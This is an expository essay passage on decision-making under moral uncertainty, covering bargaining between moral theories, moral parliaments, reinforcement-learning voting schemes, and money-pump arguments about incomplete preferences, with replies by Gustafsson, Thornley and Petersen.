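Bargaining usually avoids fanaticism, but whether it does also depends on the disagreement point. Suppose a common-sense theory with 99% credence values option A one point above option B, and a theory with 1% credence values B one point above A. If the disagreement point is 200 points worse than B according to the common-sense theory, and exactly as good as A according to the other theory, the Nash solution is B, the option favoured by the 1% theory. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt therefore describe the approach as somewhat more resistant to fanaticism than expected choiceworthiness, but not immune to it.

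### Dividing the budget

Bargaining can also begin with a division of resources. *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) describes a version in which you divide your time and money among imaginary sub-agents, each fully committed to one theory, in proportion to your credence in that theory. Sub-agents spend their shares as they like, unless two of them can find a trade that suits both.

Suppose you have 60% credence in a view on which preventing existential risks matters most, and 40% in one on which relieving poverty does. If the sub-agents representing these views have nothing to gain from a trade, 60% of your donations go to existential risk and 40% to poverty. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness would send everything to existential risk if, on the first view, it were hundreds of times more cost-effective, and could do so even if you had only 1% credence in that view. Plant thinks many people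 already divide their giving like this in response to moral uncertainty, and that the main theories don't justify it.

In another of his examples, one sub-agent wants to save lives, while the other thinks the Earth is overpopulated and wants to fund family planning. Their donations would largely cancel out, so if they have equal budgets, they may both prefer to fund poverty relief, which each considers nearly as good as its first choice. If one had £1,000 and the other £1, the richer sub-agent might still fund its first choice despite the opposition.

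A single message to a patient is harder to divide than a donation. Plant discusses the same problem with a meal, where eating meat is wrong on one view and permissible on the other. A plate with 40% of a salad and 60% of a steak would be a poor compromise, because it is still wrong on the first view and achieves very little on the second. He suggests a trade over time, in which the sub-agent that merely likes meat accepts the salad in return for something later, such as more charity work. The sub-agent with the larger share could insist on the meat, but then it could not expect cooperation when it needed it. For an overseer with 100 similar patients, dividing the letters equally would mean sending A to 50 and B to 50, which averages 7 for candour and 5.5 for kindness. The two sub-agents would do better to send D to everyone.

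Plant's approach has trouble explaining why anyone should study ethics. Each sub-agent is already certain of its theory, so from its point of view study can only change its budget. Plant imagines a philanthropist who expects more study to move her credences in two theories from 40% and 60% to 50% each. The sub-agent with 60% would lose a sixth of its budget, so it would oppose the study. A philanthropist with coherent credences shouldn't be able to predict such a shift, but if the expected change is zero, neither sub-agent has an obvious reason to pay for the study. Plant suggests adding some undecided sub-agents.

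### Who sets the agenda, and how much is on it

All these models depend on what is on the table. The delegates can agree on D only if someone thinks of writing it, which is why Newberry and Ord let them propose new options. Agenda-setting is more powerful still when three theories with equal credence rank three options as follows:

| | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Theory 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | X | Y | Z |
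| Second | Y | Z | X |
| Worst | Z | X | Y |

In a moral parliament, two-thirds of the delegates can favour X over Y, two-thirds Y over Z, and two-thirds Z over X, which is the Condorcet paradox from voting theory. If the parliament then considers the options two at a time, whichever option enters last wins, as when X beats Y and then loses to Z. Newberry and Ord call this intransitivity across decisions a major theoretical defect, because it can lead an agent through a series of choices that is worse according to every theory than another series available to it.

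A single parliament that considered all of a person's future choices together would avoid the problem, but nobody could work out what it would decide. Newberry and Ord therefore prefer to convene the parliament for particular decisions with significant moral stakes and fairly clear options. They also think it is nearly impossible to avoid fanaticism without accepting intransitivity. They cite the philosopher Nick Beckstead's result that every approach to uncertainty is reckless about tiny chances of huge gains, too timid about them, or intransitive.

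The Nash solution has a version of this problem too. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who can kill one person or let two die, and can also donate $1 million either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She has 50% credence in utilitarianism and 50% in common-sense morality. Each cell lists the utilitarian score first and the common-sense score second.

| | Kill one | Let two die |
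|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Help homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If Jenny takes the decisions together, the Nash solution is to let two die and donate to reducing extinction risk, which is nearly the best combination on both theories. If she takes them separately, she has to toss a coin for each, including the decision whether to kill someone. The four combinations are then equally likely, and the average score is zero on both theories, compared with 9 if she decides jointly.

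Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider this a serious fault, because people always have to leave something out when they describe a decision. Expected choiceworthiness gives the same answer either way if all the theories treat the two issues as separable. Plant is less troubled and takes the example as a reminder that planning a life is complicated, even for people with no moral uncertainty. But Jenny still has a problem, since she can use the method only after she has chosen how much to include.

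### Options nobody would choose

Adding an option that nobody would choose can change the bargain. Suppose the disagreement point is the worst available result for each theory. With drafts A, B and D, that is 5 for candour and 3 for kindness. At credences of 50% each, D wins with a product of 2.5 × 3 = 7.5, before applying the exponents, while A and B have products of zero. Then someone adds a draft that nobody would send, which scores 0 for candour and 3 for kindness. The disagreement point falls to (0, 3). D's product rises to 7.5 × 3 = 22.5, but B's rises to 5 × 5 = 25, so B wins. The candour delegates concede more because they would now lose more if bargaining broke down.

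Greaves and Cotton-Barratt sensibly propose setting the disagreement point using only options that are not dominated. An option is dominated if another available option is better on one theory and at least as good on all the others. With this repair, the hopeless draft has no effect. The same repair helps expected choiceworthiness when the agent rescales theories to have equal variance, so they judge the two approaches about equal on this count.

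### Whether bargaining is better than expected choiceworthiness

Newberry and Ord argue that expected choiceworthiness tends to pick extreme options over compromises. Draft C, with 6 for each quality, is such a compromise. No credences or scaling can make C the best of the three drafts, because the die roll between A and B described earlier beats it on both qualities. Many people may still think C is better than either lopsided draft.

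But it isn't clear that their own parliament would choose C. If its delegates care only about expected scores, both groups would rather give a third of the votes to A and the rest to B than vote for C. They would favour C only if they disliked risk or cared about balance, and calculations of expected choiceworthiness can include balance too.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt make a similar criticism of the Nash solution. When credence is divided between two charities and each extra pound does the same amount of good, splitting the money in proportion to the credences can be a Nash solution. So can giving all the money to one charity chosen by a weighted coin toss, because the expected scores are the same. Many people want to split their donations, but few of them would be just as happy with the coin toss. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt conclude that the Nash solution doesn't capture whatever draws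 people to splitting.

They tentatively conclude that, overall, bargaining is inferior to at least one version of expected choiceworthiness. They think the best reason to disagree would be that bargaining is more resistant to fanaticism. Plant disagrees, largely for that reason and because his version of bargaining justifies splitting. He also tentatively argues that fanaticism is worse when the uncertainty is moral than when it is factual. A one-in-a-million chance of saving a billion lives is at least a chance of something you are sure is valuable, whereas a religious conversion that is sure to happen, but whose enormous value depends on a doctrine you think almost certainly false, is probably worth nothing.

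Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested whether people's intuitions favour adding or multiplying. They asked participants to choose the "best compromise" among three health proposals that affected three equally large groups. In one scenario, the proposals cut the average cost of a medical visit by these amounts:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
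| Proposal 1 | $51 | $1 | $1 | 53 | 51 |
| Proposal 2 | $1 | $101 | $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Proposal 3 | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

The second proposal has the largest sum, and the third has the largest product. When the two methods disagreed, participants strongly preferred the option with the larger product. Moore and colleagues also gave the scenarios to language models, including GPT-4, and found important differences from the human answers.

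These results support bargaining between moral theories only indirectly. The second proposal leaves a third of the people with almost nothing, which seems unfair to them, but outvoting a theory is not unfair to anybody in the same way. Asking for the best "compromise" may also have encouraged respondents to look for an option that gave something to every group.

### Machine versions

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) built two voting systems for simple simulated agents. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest score over time. Ecoffet and Lehman gave each moral theory its own score and a credence, which a designer could set from their own beliefs or from a survey of the people affected.

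They called their first system Nash voting. Each theory has its own learning program, which starts with the same voting budget as the others. At every step, each program uses part of its budget to vote for or against the available actions. The system multiplies the votes by the theories' credences and takes the action with the highest total. The name refers to the Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing strategy alone, not to Nash's bargaining solution. The programs compete without negotiating, and the results show what a parliament loses without a way to make deals.

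Ecoffet and Lehman tested the systems on versions of the trolley problem. In one version, the agent could let a runaway trolley hit a large group, divert it towards two people, or push a large man into its path. According to VentureBeat's *Uber researchers investigate whether AI can behave ethically*, agents using Nash voting always either pushed the man or did nothing. A program with even a slight preference for its favourite action may spend its whole budget on it, which leaves no support for the compromise of diverting the trolley. For similar reasons, raising the stakes for one theory did not increase its influence.

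The other system, variance voting, doesn't let the programs vote strategically. It extends the variance method from the previous section to a series of decisions, scaling each theory by the typical spread of its scores across the situations the agent meets. The scores also have to account for other theories controlling some of the later steps. Q-learning, a common learning method, would have each program assume that its own best action will always follow, so the program would overestimate how often it would get its way. Ecoffet and Lehman instead trained the programs on what the combined system would do next.

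In slides for a 2021 conference, Lehman and Ecoffet report that variance voting responded to stakes and could choose compromises, but that adding an irrelevant option could change its decision. Nash voting had the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Lehman and Ecoffet connect this trade-off to a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow. The theorem implies that a deterministic voting system must be a dictatorship, sometimes choose an option that every voter ranks below another, or let irrelevant options affect the result.

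*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) uses arguments instead of votes. For each way a plan could turn out, the planner checks whether someone looking back could reasonably object. An objection counts if another plan led to a better result on some moral theory and was also expected to do better on that theory beforehand. For example, if a company tries and fails to develop a life-saving drug, the failure is not grounds for objection if trying was expected to do better than not trying. The planner weights the objections to each outcome by that outcome's probability, adds them up, and picks the plan with the lowest total. Designers rank the theories, with ties allowed, rather than assigning credences to them, and a higher-ranked theory can block objections from a lower-ranked one.

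Their test case is Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla, who might then die without it. When Hal's welfare and Carla's had equal rank, the planner chose stealing, with an objection score of 0.109, which was above zero because Hal might steal the insulin and die anyway. Adding an absolute rule against stealing, at the same rank, didn't change the plan but raised the score to 0.237. When Carla's welfare ranked first, Hal had to wait at home, because no risk to her was permissible.

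The score is useful because it records how much the chosen plan leaves open to objection, which a simple vote would not. But the planner counts objections from each theory separately, so listing two versions of the same theory would count its objections twice. My Favourite Theory has the same counting problem, which proportional seats were supposed to avoid. Kolker and colleagues also expect computing time to grow exponentially with the size of the problem, and recommend the current planner only for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny. Their version of Hal's case had 286 combinations of situation and time.

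## How unresolved preferences can be exploited

An agent with unresolved value conflicts may lose out over a series of choices even if no single choice is objectionable. Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published the first example of such a money pump in 1955, crediting it to Norman Dalkey. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, presents it as a story about a corrupt dean. You have an offer of a full professorship at $5,000. You would rather be an assistant professor at $6,000, because the pay is so much better. But you would rather be an associate professor at $5,500 than an assistant professor, because you would gain prestige for slightly less money. For the same reason, you would rather be a full professor than an associate professor. The dean charges $20 for each change of contract. After three changes, you have your original offer back and are $60 poorer,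 and the dean can repeat the process.

If you know all the dean's offers in advance, you can avoid this by working backwards from the last one (backward induction). At the last offer, you would pay to exchange the associate professorship for the full one. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave you with the full professorship and less money, and you prefer the assistant professorship to that. So you accept only the first offer, paying $20 to become an assistant professor, a job you prefer to the one you had.

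*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz 2020) gets round this defence by changing the order of the offers. The dean first invites you to pay $20 to keep the full professorship and end the discussion. If you refuse, he offers the associate post for nothing, and if you refuse that too, he offers the assistant post for nothing. You would accept the last offer. The second offer is therefore in effect a choice between the associate and assistant posts, and you would take the associate post. That makes the first offer a choice between being a full professor with $20 less and being an associate professor. You pay the $20, although you could have kept the full professorship for free by refusing all three offers.

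Backward induction usually relies on the doubtful assumption that people would still trust their own judgment at a point they could reach only by making a mistake. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz don't need that assumption, because in their version every choice that backward induction recommends ends the series. They also describe a longer version that extracts a million dollars from someone whose preferences remain cyclic despite price differences of one cent.

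### From A to B to a worse A

The overseer comparing drafts A and B has a gap in its preferences rather than a cycle. Suppose it holds A (9 for candour, 3 for kindness) and is offered B (5 and 8) in exchange. It has no preference between them, so it may accept. It is then offered A-minus, a careless copy of A with 8.5 for candour and 2.5 for kindness. A-minus totals 2.5 + 6*w*, where *w* is the weight on candour, and this is more than B's total if *w* is above 0.61. The overseer's range for *w* is 0.3 to 0.7, so it has no preference here either and may accept again. It now has a draft that is half a point worse than A at every weight.

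The overseer could have kept A, or kept B after the first exchange. Gustafsson calls a money pump "forcing" if a rational agent has to go along with it at every step, and this one is not forcing. It is also a poor scheme for the exploiter, who may end up having only exchanged B for A.

How much the overseer can lose depends on the width of the gap. A's marks can each fall by almost 1.3 points before B is better at every weight, so the overseer can lose at most that much in one circuit. If it narrowed its range of weights to between 0.5 and 0.6, the limit would be 0.4 points. Further circuits can add to the loss if B also gets worse.

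Indifference would not expose the overseer in the same way. If it thought A and B equally good, it would refuse to exchange B for anything worse than A. Gustafsson points out that merely relabelling indifference as a gap would not make an agent with complete preferences any easier to exploit. The danger comes from still having no preference after one option gets slightly worse.

Wlodek Rabinowicz has an example that shows how this can happen to an agent with several rankings. On one ranking, B is better than A, which is better than A-minus. On the other, A is better than A-minus, which is better than B. The overseer has both rankings in its range:

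| Weight on candour | A | B | A-minus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.4 | 6.8 | 4.9 |
| 0.65 | 6.9 | 6.05 | 6.4 |

It can defend the first exchange by citing a weight of 0.4 and the second by citing 0.65, but no single weight justifies both. Levi's rule permits any option that is best on some ranking, so it gives no protection if the overseer applies it to each exchange separately.

### Why Gustafsson thinks preferences must be complete

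Many decision theorists don't think rationality requires completeness. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) lists Leonard Savage, Robert Aumann, Truman Bewley and Michael Mandler among those who have argued against it. A common defence of completeness is that "people, in the end, make choices", but the overseer can send B without preferring it, so its choice doesn't prove that it has a ranking.

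Gustafsson offers a different defence. He tries to show that an agent with a gap can face a money pump in which it has to pay. The argument begins with the simple exchange of A for B and then B for A-minus, and asks where the overseer would go wrong if it made both exchanges:

1. Making both exchanges is irrational, because the overseer knew the offers in advance and could have kept A.
2. If a sequence of choices is irrational, and the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one of the choices is irrational.
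3. Exchanging B for A-minus is not irrational, because A is no longer available and the overseer doesn't prefer B to A-minus.
4. So if the overseer makes both exchanges, its mistake is to give up A.
5. Whether a choice is rational now cannot depend on what the agent will in fact do later.
6. So giving up A is irrational even if the overseer would go on to keep B.

The conclusion is that, as a precaution, an agent should not give up an option for a later choice between a worse version of it and something the agent doesn't prefer to that worse version. Gustafsson supports this rule by arguing that someone who had made both exchanges would regret giving up A, since that was when they turned down something better than what they have now.

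An overseer that follows this rule will never start the simple pump. Gustafsson then builds a pump that uses the rule against the overseer.

### The Precaution Money Pump

The overseer starts with A and knows it will get up to four offers. If it accepts one, the series ends, and if it declines all four, it keeps A. The pump needs two more drafts. A-double-minus is another half point worse than A-minus on each quality, and B-minus is half a point worse than B on each.

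| Offer | Draft it gets by accepting | What declining may lead to | What the overseer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A-minus (8.5, 2.5) | A-double-minus or B | Accepts |
| 2 | A-double-minus (8, 2) | B | May accept or decline |
| 3 | B (5, 8) | A or B-minus | Accepts |
| 4 | B-minus (4.5, 7.5) | A (9, 3) | May accept or decline |

Backward induction starts at the bottom of the table. At offer 4, A is better than B-minus only if *w* is above 0.5. The overseer has no preference between them, so it might choose either.

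At offer 3, it can have B immediately. If it declines, it might end up with B-minus, which is worse than B, or with A, which it doesn't prefer to B. Declining could therefore leave it worse off but not better off, so the rule of precaution requires it to take B.

The overseer can predict this at offer 2, where its real choice is between A-double-minus and B. A-double-minus is better if *w* is above two-thirds. That threshold is just inside the range, so the overseer again has no preference and might choose either.

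At offer 1, the overseer can have A-minus. If it declines, it might end up with A-double-minus, which is worse, or with B, which it doesn't prefer to A-minus. Precaution therefore requires it to accept. It gives up half a point of candour and half a point of kindness, although it could have kept A by declining every offer.

Unlike the simple pump, this one leaves the overseer no rational alternative if Gustafsson's principles are right. He also shows that the result doesn't depend on how the overseer would behave after making an irrational choice. He says that if the gap remains after small changes in price, an exploiter can make the series much longer and demand a large payment at the start.

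On Gustafsson's account, the overseer pays to protect itself from its own later choices. It could decide at the start to decline every offer, but it can't count on itself to stick to that decision. Once it reaches offer 3, taking B is the only rational choice, and before that it might take A-double-minus. This result is rather surprising, because the overseer would seem to need only to remember its decision at each offer.

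### Whether past choices matter

The argument depends above all on a principle that Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability. Under this principle, whether a choice is rational depends only on the options the agent can still reach. In the simple pump, an overseer that has exchanged A for B should therefore treat the offer of A-minus exactly as if it had held B from the start. Gustafsson thinks that letting the lost chance to keep A affect the choice would be like throwing good money after bad, because the overseer can no longer get A back.

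Line 3 of his argument relies on this principle. If it is false, the overseer may say that accepting A-minus is wrong *because* it gave up A earlier. It could then safely make the first exchange and refuse the second, so it would have no reason to follow the rule of precaution. Agents that use memory or plans to avoid exploitation have to reject or limit separability.

The principle is quite plausible for ordinary losses. An expensive ticket is no reason to sit through a bad film. The overseer's case is a little different, because remembering A prevents a loss rather than leading to one. The overseer also doesn't have to act against its preferences, since it doesn't prefer A-minus to B. Gustafsson can reply that it doesn't prefer B to A-minus either, so it is using history to choose between two options that its values leave unranked. Whether it may do that is a large part of the dispute about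 completeness.

Gustafsson's other assumptions also matter, although some are easier to accept:

- **Exploitability.** It is irrational to pay for what one knew one could have kept for free. Preferences that force an otherwise rational agent to do this, even in an unlikely situation, are themselves irrational.
- **Foresight.** The agent uses backward induction, at least at points it can reach without making a mistake.
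- **Blame.** An irrational sequence must contain an irrational choice, unless the agent's beliefs or preferences are already irrational.
- **Independence from the future.** What the agent will actually do later can't affect whether its choice now is rational.
- **Symmetry.** If a gap survives a small worsening of one option, it also survives a small worsening of the other. The overseer's gap meets this condition, as its range of weights shows.

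Rabinowicz uses his pair of rankings to challenge the assumption about blame. He thinks neither exchange is irrational, since one of the overseer's rankings supports each, but making both is irrational because A-minus is worse than A on every ranking. Gustafsson answers that a rule forbidding only the sequence, and neither exchange in it, would be useless because it would never require the overseer to do anything differently at any moment. If the rule does apply at the last exchange, because that exchange would complete the sequence, then that exchange is irrational after all. This is a good reply, but the last exchange could still be irrational because of what came before, and only separability rules that out.

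The assumption about the future is harder to accept when the agent knows itself well. Suppose the overseer is certain that it would break any tie between B and a version of A by choosing B. Giving up A for a choice between the two then seems harmless. Gustafsson says that the rule of precaution still applies, because his argument doesn't depend on how confident the agent is. He suggests that the objection seems strong because people think it would be irrational to abandon the tie-breaking rule later, a view that conflicts with separability. But one can be sure of what one will do without thinking that doing otherwise would be irrational, as when a person who always takes the window seat predicts that they will take it tomorrow.

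*There are no coherence theorems* argues that the conclusions of money-pump arguments are not theorems, because each argument needs substantive assumptions that might be false. They can still be good arguments, but someone can accept all of Gustafsson's reasoning about the four offers and reject one of the principles behind it.

Gustafsson argues for completeness again in a later paper, "A behavioural money-pump argument for completeness". Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, cite that paper and the 2022 book for the claim that incomplete preferences leave an agent open to money pumps. They caution that inferring irrationality from exploitability would require showing that agents with more orthodox preferences are safe from exploitation, and answering the many objections to the inference.

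Completeness matters to Gustafsson partly because his other arguments rest on it. He defends four axioms that together imply expected utility theory, according to which an agent ranks risky options by the average value of their outcomes, weighted by probability. His money pump for transitivity relies on completeness, and his pump for the next axiom relies on both completeness and transitivity. Someone who rejects completeness can resist much of the case for the rest of the theory.

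Completeness does not require an agent to have considered every pair of options. Gustafsson compares an agent's preferences to a calculator, which can add any two numbers it receives without storing every sum in advance. This answers the objection that nobody has opinions about everything, but the overseer's preferences are still incomplete, because it has compared A and B carefully and still doesn't rank them.

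### Which ways of combining theories are exposed

These published results concern preferences in general. Applying them to methods for combining moral theories takes some inference, because a method is vulnerable only if it produces the kinds of preferences that can be exploited.

**Fixed exchange rates.** Expected choiceworthiness is safe from exploitation if the credences and the scale stay fixed and each theory scores every option. An overseer with equal credence in weights of 0.4 and 0.65 prefers B to A, so it exchanges A for B and then refuses to exchange B for A-minus, which it ranks below both. Its preferences conform to expected utility theory, and Gustafsson argues that such an agent avoids exploitation if it uses foresight, even when the series of offers is infinite. His argument is published, but the claim that this kind of weighing fits his description is an inference.

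The overseer can still change its credences when it learns something. But if its credences depend on which option it is evaluating, as in Szabo and Modgil's method, the method can favour an option that every theory ranks below another. An agent that traded on the resulting scores could end up worse off according to every theory after a single exchange, rather than a series of them.

An overseer that rescales its theories whenever the options change can end up paying to stop someone from adding a draft it would never send. Suppose it has 60% credence that only candour matters and 40% that only kindness does. Following Lockhart, it gives each theory's best available option a score of 1 and its worst a score of 0. When drafts A and B are the only options, A wins by 0.6 to 0.4. Then someone adds a third draft, with marks of 0 for candour and 3 for kindness. The gap between the best and worst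 candour marks grows from 4 to 9, so each point of candour now counts for less than half as much as before.

| | A | B | Hopeless draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaled candour | 1 | 0.56 | 0 |
| Rescaled kindness | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Expected score | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0 |

B now wins. Suppose the overseer holds A and knows it must make its final choice tomorrow, with the hopeless draft among the options. Today, someone offers to end the decision immediately if it accepts A-minus. The overseer predicts that it would choose B tomorrow, so it compares A-minus with B alone, and A-minus wins by 0.6 to 0.4. It therefore accepts A-minus, although it could have waited and chosen A. Rescaling to equal variances gives the same result with these numbers.

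Elga and Gustafsson prove something similar about agents who dislike unclear evidence. Suppose one medical procedure has a known 50% chance of success, and all you know about two new ones is that exactly one of them would work. If you prefer the known procedure to each of the new ones, you are averse to ambiguity. They show that, under fairly general conditions, such an agent will have a preference that it expects to reverse whichever way some question turns out. It prefers X to Y now, but would prefer Y to X once it learned the answer, whether that was yes or no. It will therefore pay a small penalty to keep X without learning the answer, although it could learn the answer and still choose X for free. This part of their argument needs only the expected reversal, whatever its cause. The overseer's preference reverses because its options change, not because it learns something, but it also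 pays because it doesn't trust its later choice.

Ignoring dominated options would remove the hopeless draft, but some exposure to exploitation would remain, because rescaling scores separately for each pair of options can also produce a cycle. With only two options, rescaling gives every theory that ranks one above the other the same gap between its scores, however strong its preference. The comparison then amounts to a vote weighted by credence, and such votes can produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

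An overseer that applies the Nash bargaining solution to each choice separately can be exploited even if it looks ahead. Suppose the candour and kindness theories have equal credence, and a coin toss between their favourite options decides if they can't agree. The overseer holds A, can exchange it for B, and can then exchange B for A-minus. At the second exchange, the theories favour different drafts, so the overseer would toss the coin. On average, that toss is worth 6.75 points of candour and 5.25 of kindness, while keeping A is worth 9 and 3. The theories therefore disagree about the first exchange too, and the overseer tosses a coin there as well. This gives it a one-in-four chance of ending up with A-minus.

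If bargaining between the theories covered the whole series at once, A-minus would have no chance of being chosen, because both theories rank A above it. The calculation is an inference, but Greaves and Cotton-Barratt have published an example of a closely related fault, in which Jenny loses by making her two decisions separately. Her loss is far larger than the overseer's and doesn't require an exploiter.

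A moral parliament may vote afresh at each step, with each theory holding a fixed number of seats and the most votes winning. If there are only two theories, the larger one wins every time, so the parliament is as consistent as that theory. With three theories, the parliament can be fully exposed to exploitation. Gustafsson lists majority rule among the sources of cyclic preferences, and the dean's revised scheme shows how an exploiter could use such a cycle.

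A parliament gives equal numbers of seats to the three theories from the Condorcet paradox, which rank the options XYZ, YZX and ZXY. The parliament starts with X. An exploiter first offers to swap X for X-minus, which is slightly worse than X on all three theories but still better than Y on Theories 1 and 3. If the parliament declines, the exploiter offers Y, and if it declines again, Z. Accepting any offer ends the series. The delegates look ahead and vote sincerely on what each choice would lead to.

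| Offer | What the vote is really between | Theories in the majority | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Z and X | 2 and 3 | Z |
| 2 | Y and Z | 1 and 2 | Y |
| 1 | X-minus and Y | 1 and 3 | X-minus |

The parliament accepts X-minus, although every delegate prefers X. An agent that rescaled its theories for each pair of options would make the same choices, because each of its comparisons would also be a vote among three equally likely theories.

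Negotiation could protect the parliament from exploitation, because all the delegates would gain by agreeing at the outset to refuse every offer, but the agreement would be hard to keep. At offer 3, the delegates for Theories 2 and 3 both prefer Z to X, and together they have enough votes to accept the offer. If the agreement doesn't bind later votes, nothing stops them, and the delegates for Theory 1 know this when they decide whether to accept X-minus.

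## Decision rules that prevent exploitation, and their costs

An overseer with a preference gap can protect itself more easily than the parliament's delegates can, because it can refuse a bad exchange without losing anything it prefers. To do so, it only needs to remember the options it has turned down.

The rule is never to choose an option that is worse than one you passed up earlier. In the simple money pump, the overseer trades A for B and is then offered A-minus, the careless copy of A. It has no preference between B and A-minus, but it remembers passing up A, which is better than A-minus at every weight. It therefore refuses A-minus and keeps B, which is no worse than A.

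The philosopher Elliott Thornley defended this rule in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). He found that none of the theorems people usually cite proves that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will sometimes do worse than it could have by its own standards, though it is a common belief among people who work on AI safety that this has been proved. The best known theorem, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that an agent's preferences can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms, including completeness. It isn't about exploitation. Another, the complete class theorem, does concern inferior policies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. That leaves the money-pump arguments, and Thornley's rule is meant to show that an agent can escape the ones for completeness.

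The rule would be unattractive if it sometimes made the overseer take a draft it liked less. Thornley argues that this never happens if the overseer has transitive preferences, knows which offers are coming, and reasons backwards from the last one. Suppose the overseer gave up draft P for a later choice between Q and R. The rule would go against the overseer's preferences only if the overseer preferred Q to R but the rule excluded Q because it was worse than P. Both Q and R would then be worse than P, so an overseer that looked ahead would have kept P.

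Even with memory, the overseer can miss an improvement. Suppose it can exchange A for B and then B for A-plus (9.5 and 3.5). If it refuses the first exchange, it hasn't chosen anything worse than a draft it passed up, but it ends with A when it could have had a better version of A. Thornley addresses this with a broader rule, the Caprice Rule, which applies to whole sequences of choices. The agent rejects a sequence if another available one leads to a result that is at least as good on all the agent's rankings and better on at least one. It picks freely among the rest. The overseer may then end with B or A-plus, but not with A. The rule also forbids it from accepting A-minus at the start of the Precaution Money Pump, since it could keep A by declining all four offers.

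In effect, the Caprice Rule is Sen's maximality test applied to plans instead of single options. An overseer that prefers Levi's stricter test could also apply it to plans, because a plan that is best at some weight can't be worse than another plan at every weight.

### What Petersen proved

Also in 2023, Sami Petersen formalized a similar idea. He calls an agent *unexploitable* if its preferences can never force it to accept a sure loss. He calls it *opportunistic* if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when its preferences would allow it to. An overseer that might keep A when it could have had A-plus may be unexploitable, but it isn't opportunistic. An agent with both properties is *invulnerable*.

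Petersen starts from strong maximality, a test for single choices that he takes from the philosopher Richard Bradley. The agent first removes every option to which it prefers another, as Sen's rule requires. It then removes any remaining option that it considers exactly as good as one it has already removed, and repeats this step until there are no more to remove. The extra step changes nothing for an overseer that scores drafts over a range of weights. Such an overseer considers two drafts equally good only if their scores match at every weight, so anything better than one is also better than the other. The step matters for agents whose preferences are not transitive.

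Under Petersen's dynamic version, a plan is permissible now if it passes the test among the plans still open, and if no rival that also passes now was acceptable at an earlier point when this plan was not. At the start of the exchanges from A to B to A-minus, ending with B is acceptable, but ending with A-minus is not, because A is better than A-minus. Once A is no longer available, B and A-minus both pass the test, but the second condition rules out A-minus.

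Petersen proves that an agent that knows its options can't be forced into a loss, even if it never looks ahead, provided that its preferences meet Suzumura's condition, which is weaker than transitivity. Opportunism, which means never ending with a result worse than another available one, requires more. Petersen first considers a "naive" planner, which at each step picks a permissible plan from those still open and begins to carry it out, without predicting its own later choices. Under his rule, a plan this agent accepts now will still be acceptable later, and any plan it accepts later was acceptable all along, so the agent is opportunistic. The proof extends to uncertain situations if the agent's preferences stay the same and the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it.

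A "sophisticated" planner predicts its own later choices and reasons backwards from them. For this agent, Petersen can drop the assumption about probabilities but not the memory clause. He shows that without the clause, strong maximality doesn't guarantee opportunism, because backward induction compares options only locally.

The guarantee is relative to what the agent knew. If a better draft turns up after the overseer has made a choice that rules it out, the overseer loses something, but an overseer with a complete ranking and the same information would too. Petersen gives his agents precise probabilities, so his theorems don't cover agents whose beliefs and values are both indeterminate.

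The economists Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden had reached a more general result in 2001. They defined invulnerability to money pumps and a requirement of "maximal opportunism", and showed that behaviour can meet both without satisfying any of the standard consistency assumptions. They had to add two further conditions to maximal opportunism to recover the standard theory. Together these imply that the agent chooses according to a complete ranking and obeys the sure-thing principle, which is roughly that a choice between two gambles should ignore the circumstances in which they pay the same. Anyone deriving completeness from the danger of exploitation must therefore defend a further condition, such as separability in Gustafsson's argument.

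### Why a past option should matter now

In a direct reply to Thornley, Gustafsson accepts that an agent could remember enough to follow the rule. But he objects that the overseer has no reason to refuse when someone offers A-minus for B, because nothing still available is better than A-minus, and the fact that the overseer could once have chosen A "should not concern" it. He adds that the wish to avoid money pumps can't justify the rule by itself, because completing one's preferences avoids them too.

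He classes the rule as a cautious form of resolute choice, an approach the philosopher Edward McClennen set out in 1990. A resolute agent chooses the best plan at the start and carries it out, even if it would choose differently at a later step if it had no earlier plan. A section of Gustafsson's book covers the problems with escaping money pumps this way.

Resolve can require people to act against their preferences. If the professor with cyclic preferences resolves to accept only the dean's first exchange, he will soon have to turn down an associate professorship that he prefers to the job he then holds. The overseer's resolve is much easier to defend, because its plan never goes against a preference.

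Gustafsson's own principles allow the overseer to keep B at that point. If it always does so, Gustafsson could never call its final choice irrational. He can still criticise its earlier choice to give up A, but only by using his rule of precaution, which is doubtful for an overseer that can predict its own choices.

Thornley is instead willing to grant that the agent has no reason to refuse A-minus at the second exchange. His claim is about what advanced artificial agents will do, and they might follow the rule whether or not rationality requires it. Gustafsson sees no reason why artificial agents would be less inclined than others to ignore the past. Thornley's reply also gives little guidance to an overseer that wants to know what it ought to do, so the defence from resolute choice matters more here.

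### Whether an agent with gaps will close them

John Wentworth and David Lorell raised a different worry, also in 2023. An agent with gaps in its preferences may be able to avoid losses, but it could do better by committing in advance to more complete preferences, so the gaps will tend to disappear. Wentworth had argued for the opposite view four years earlier.

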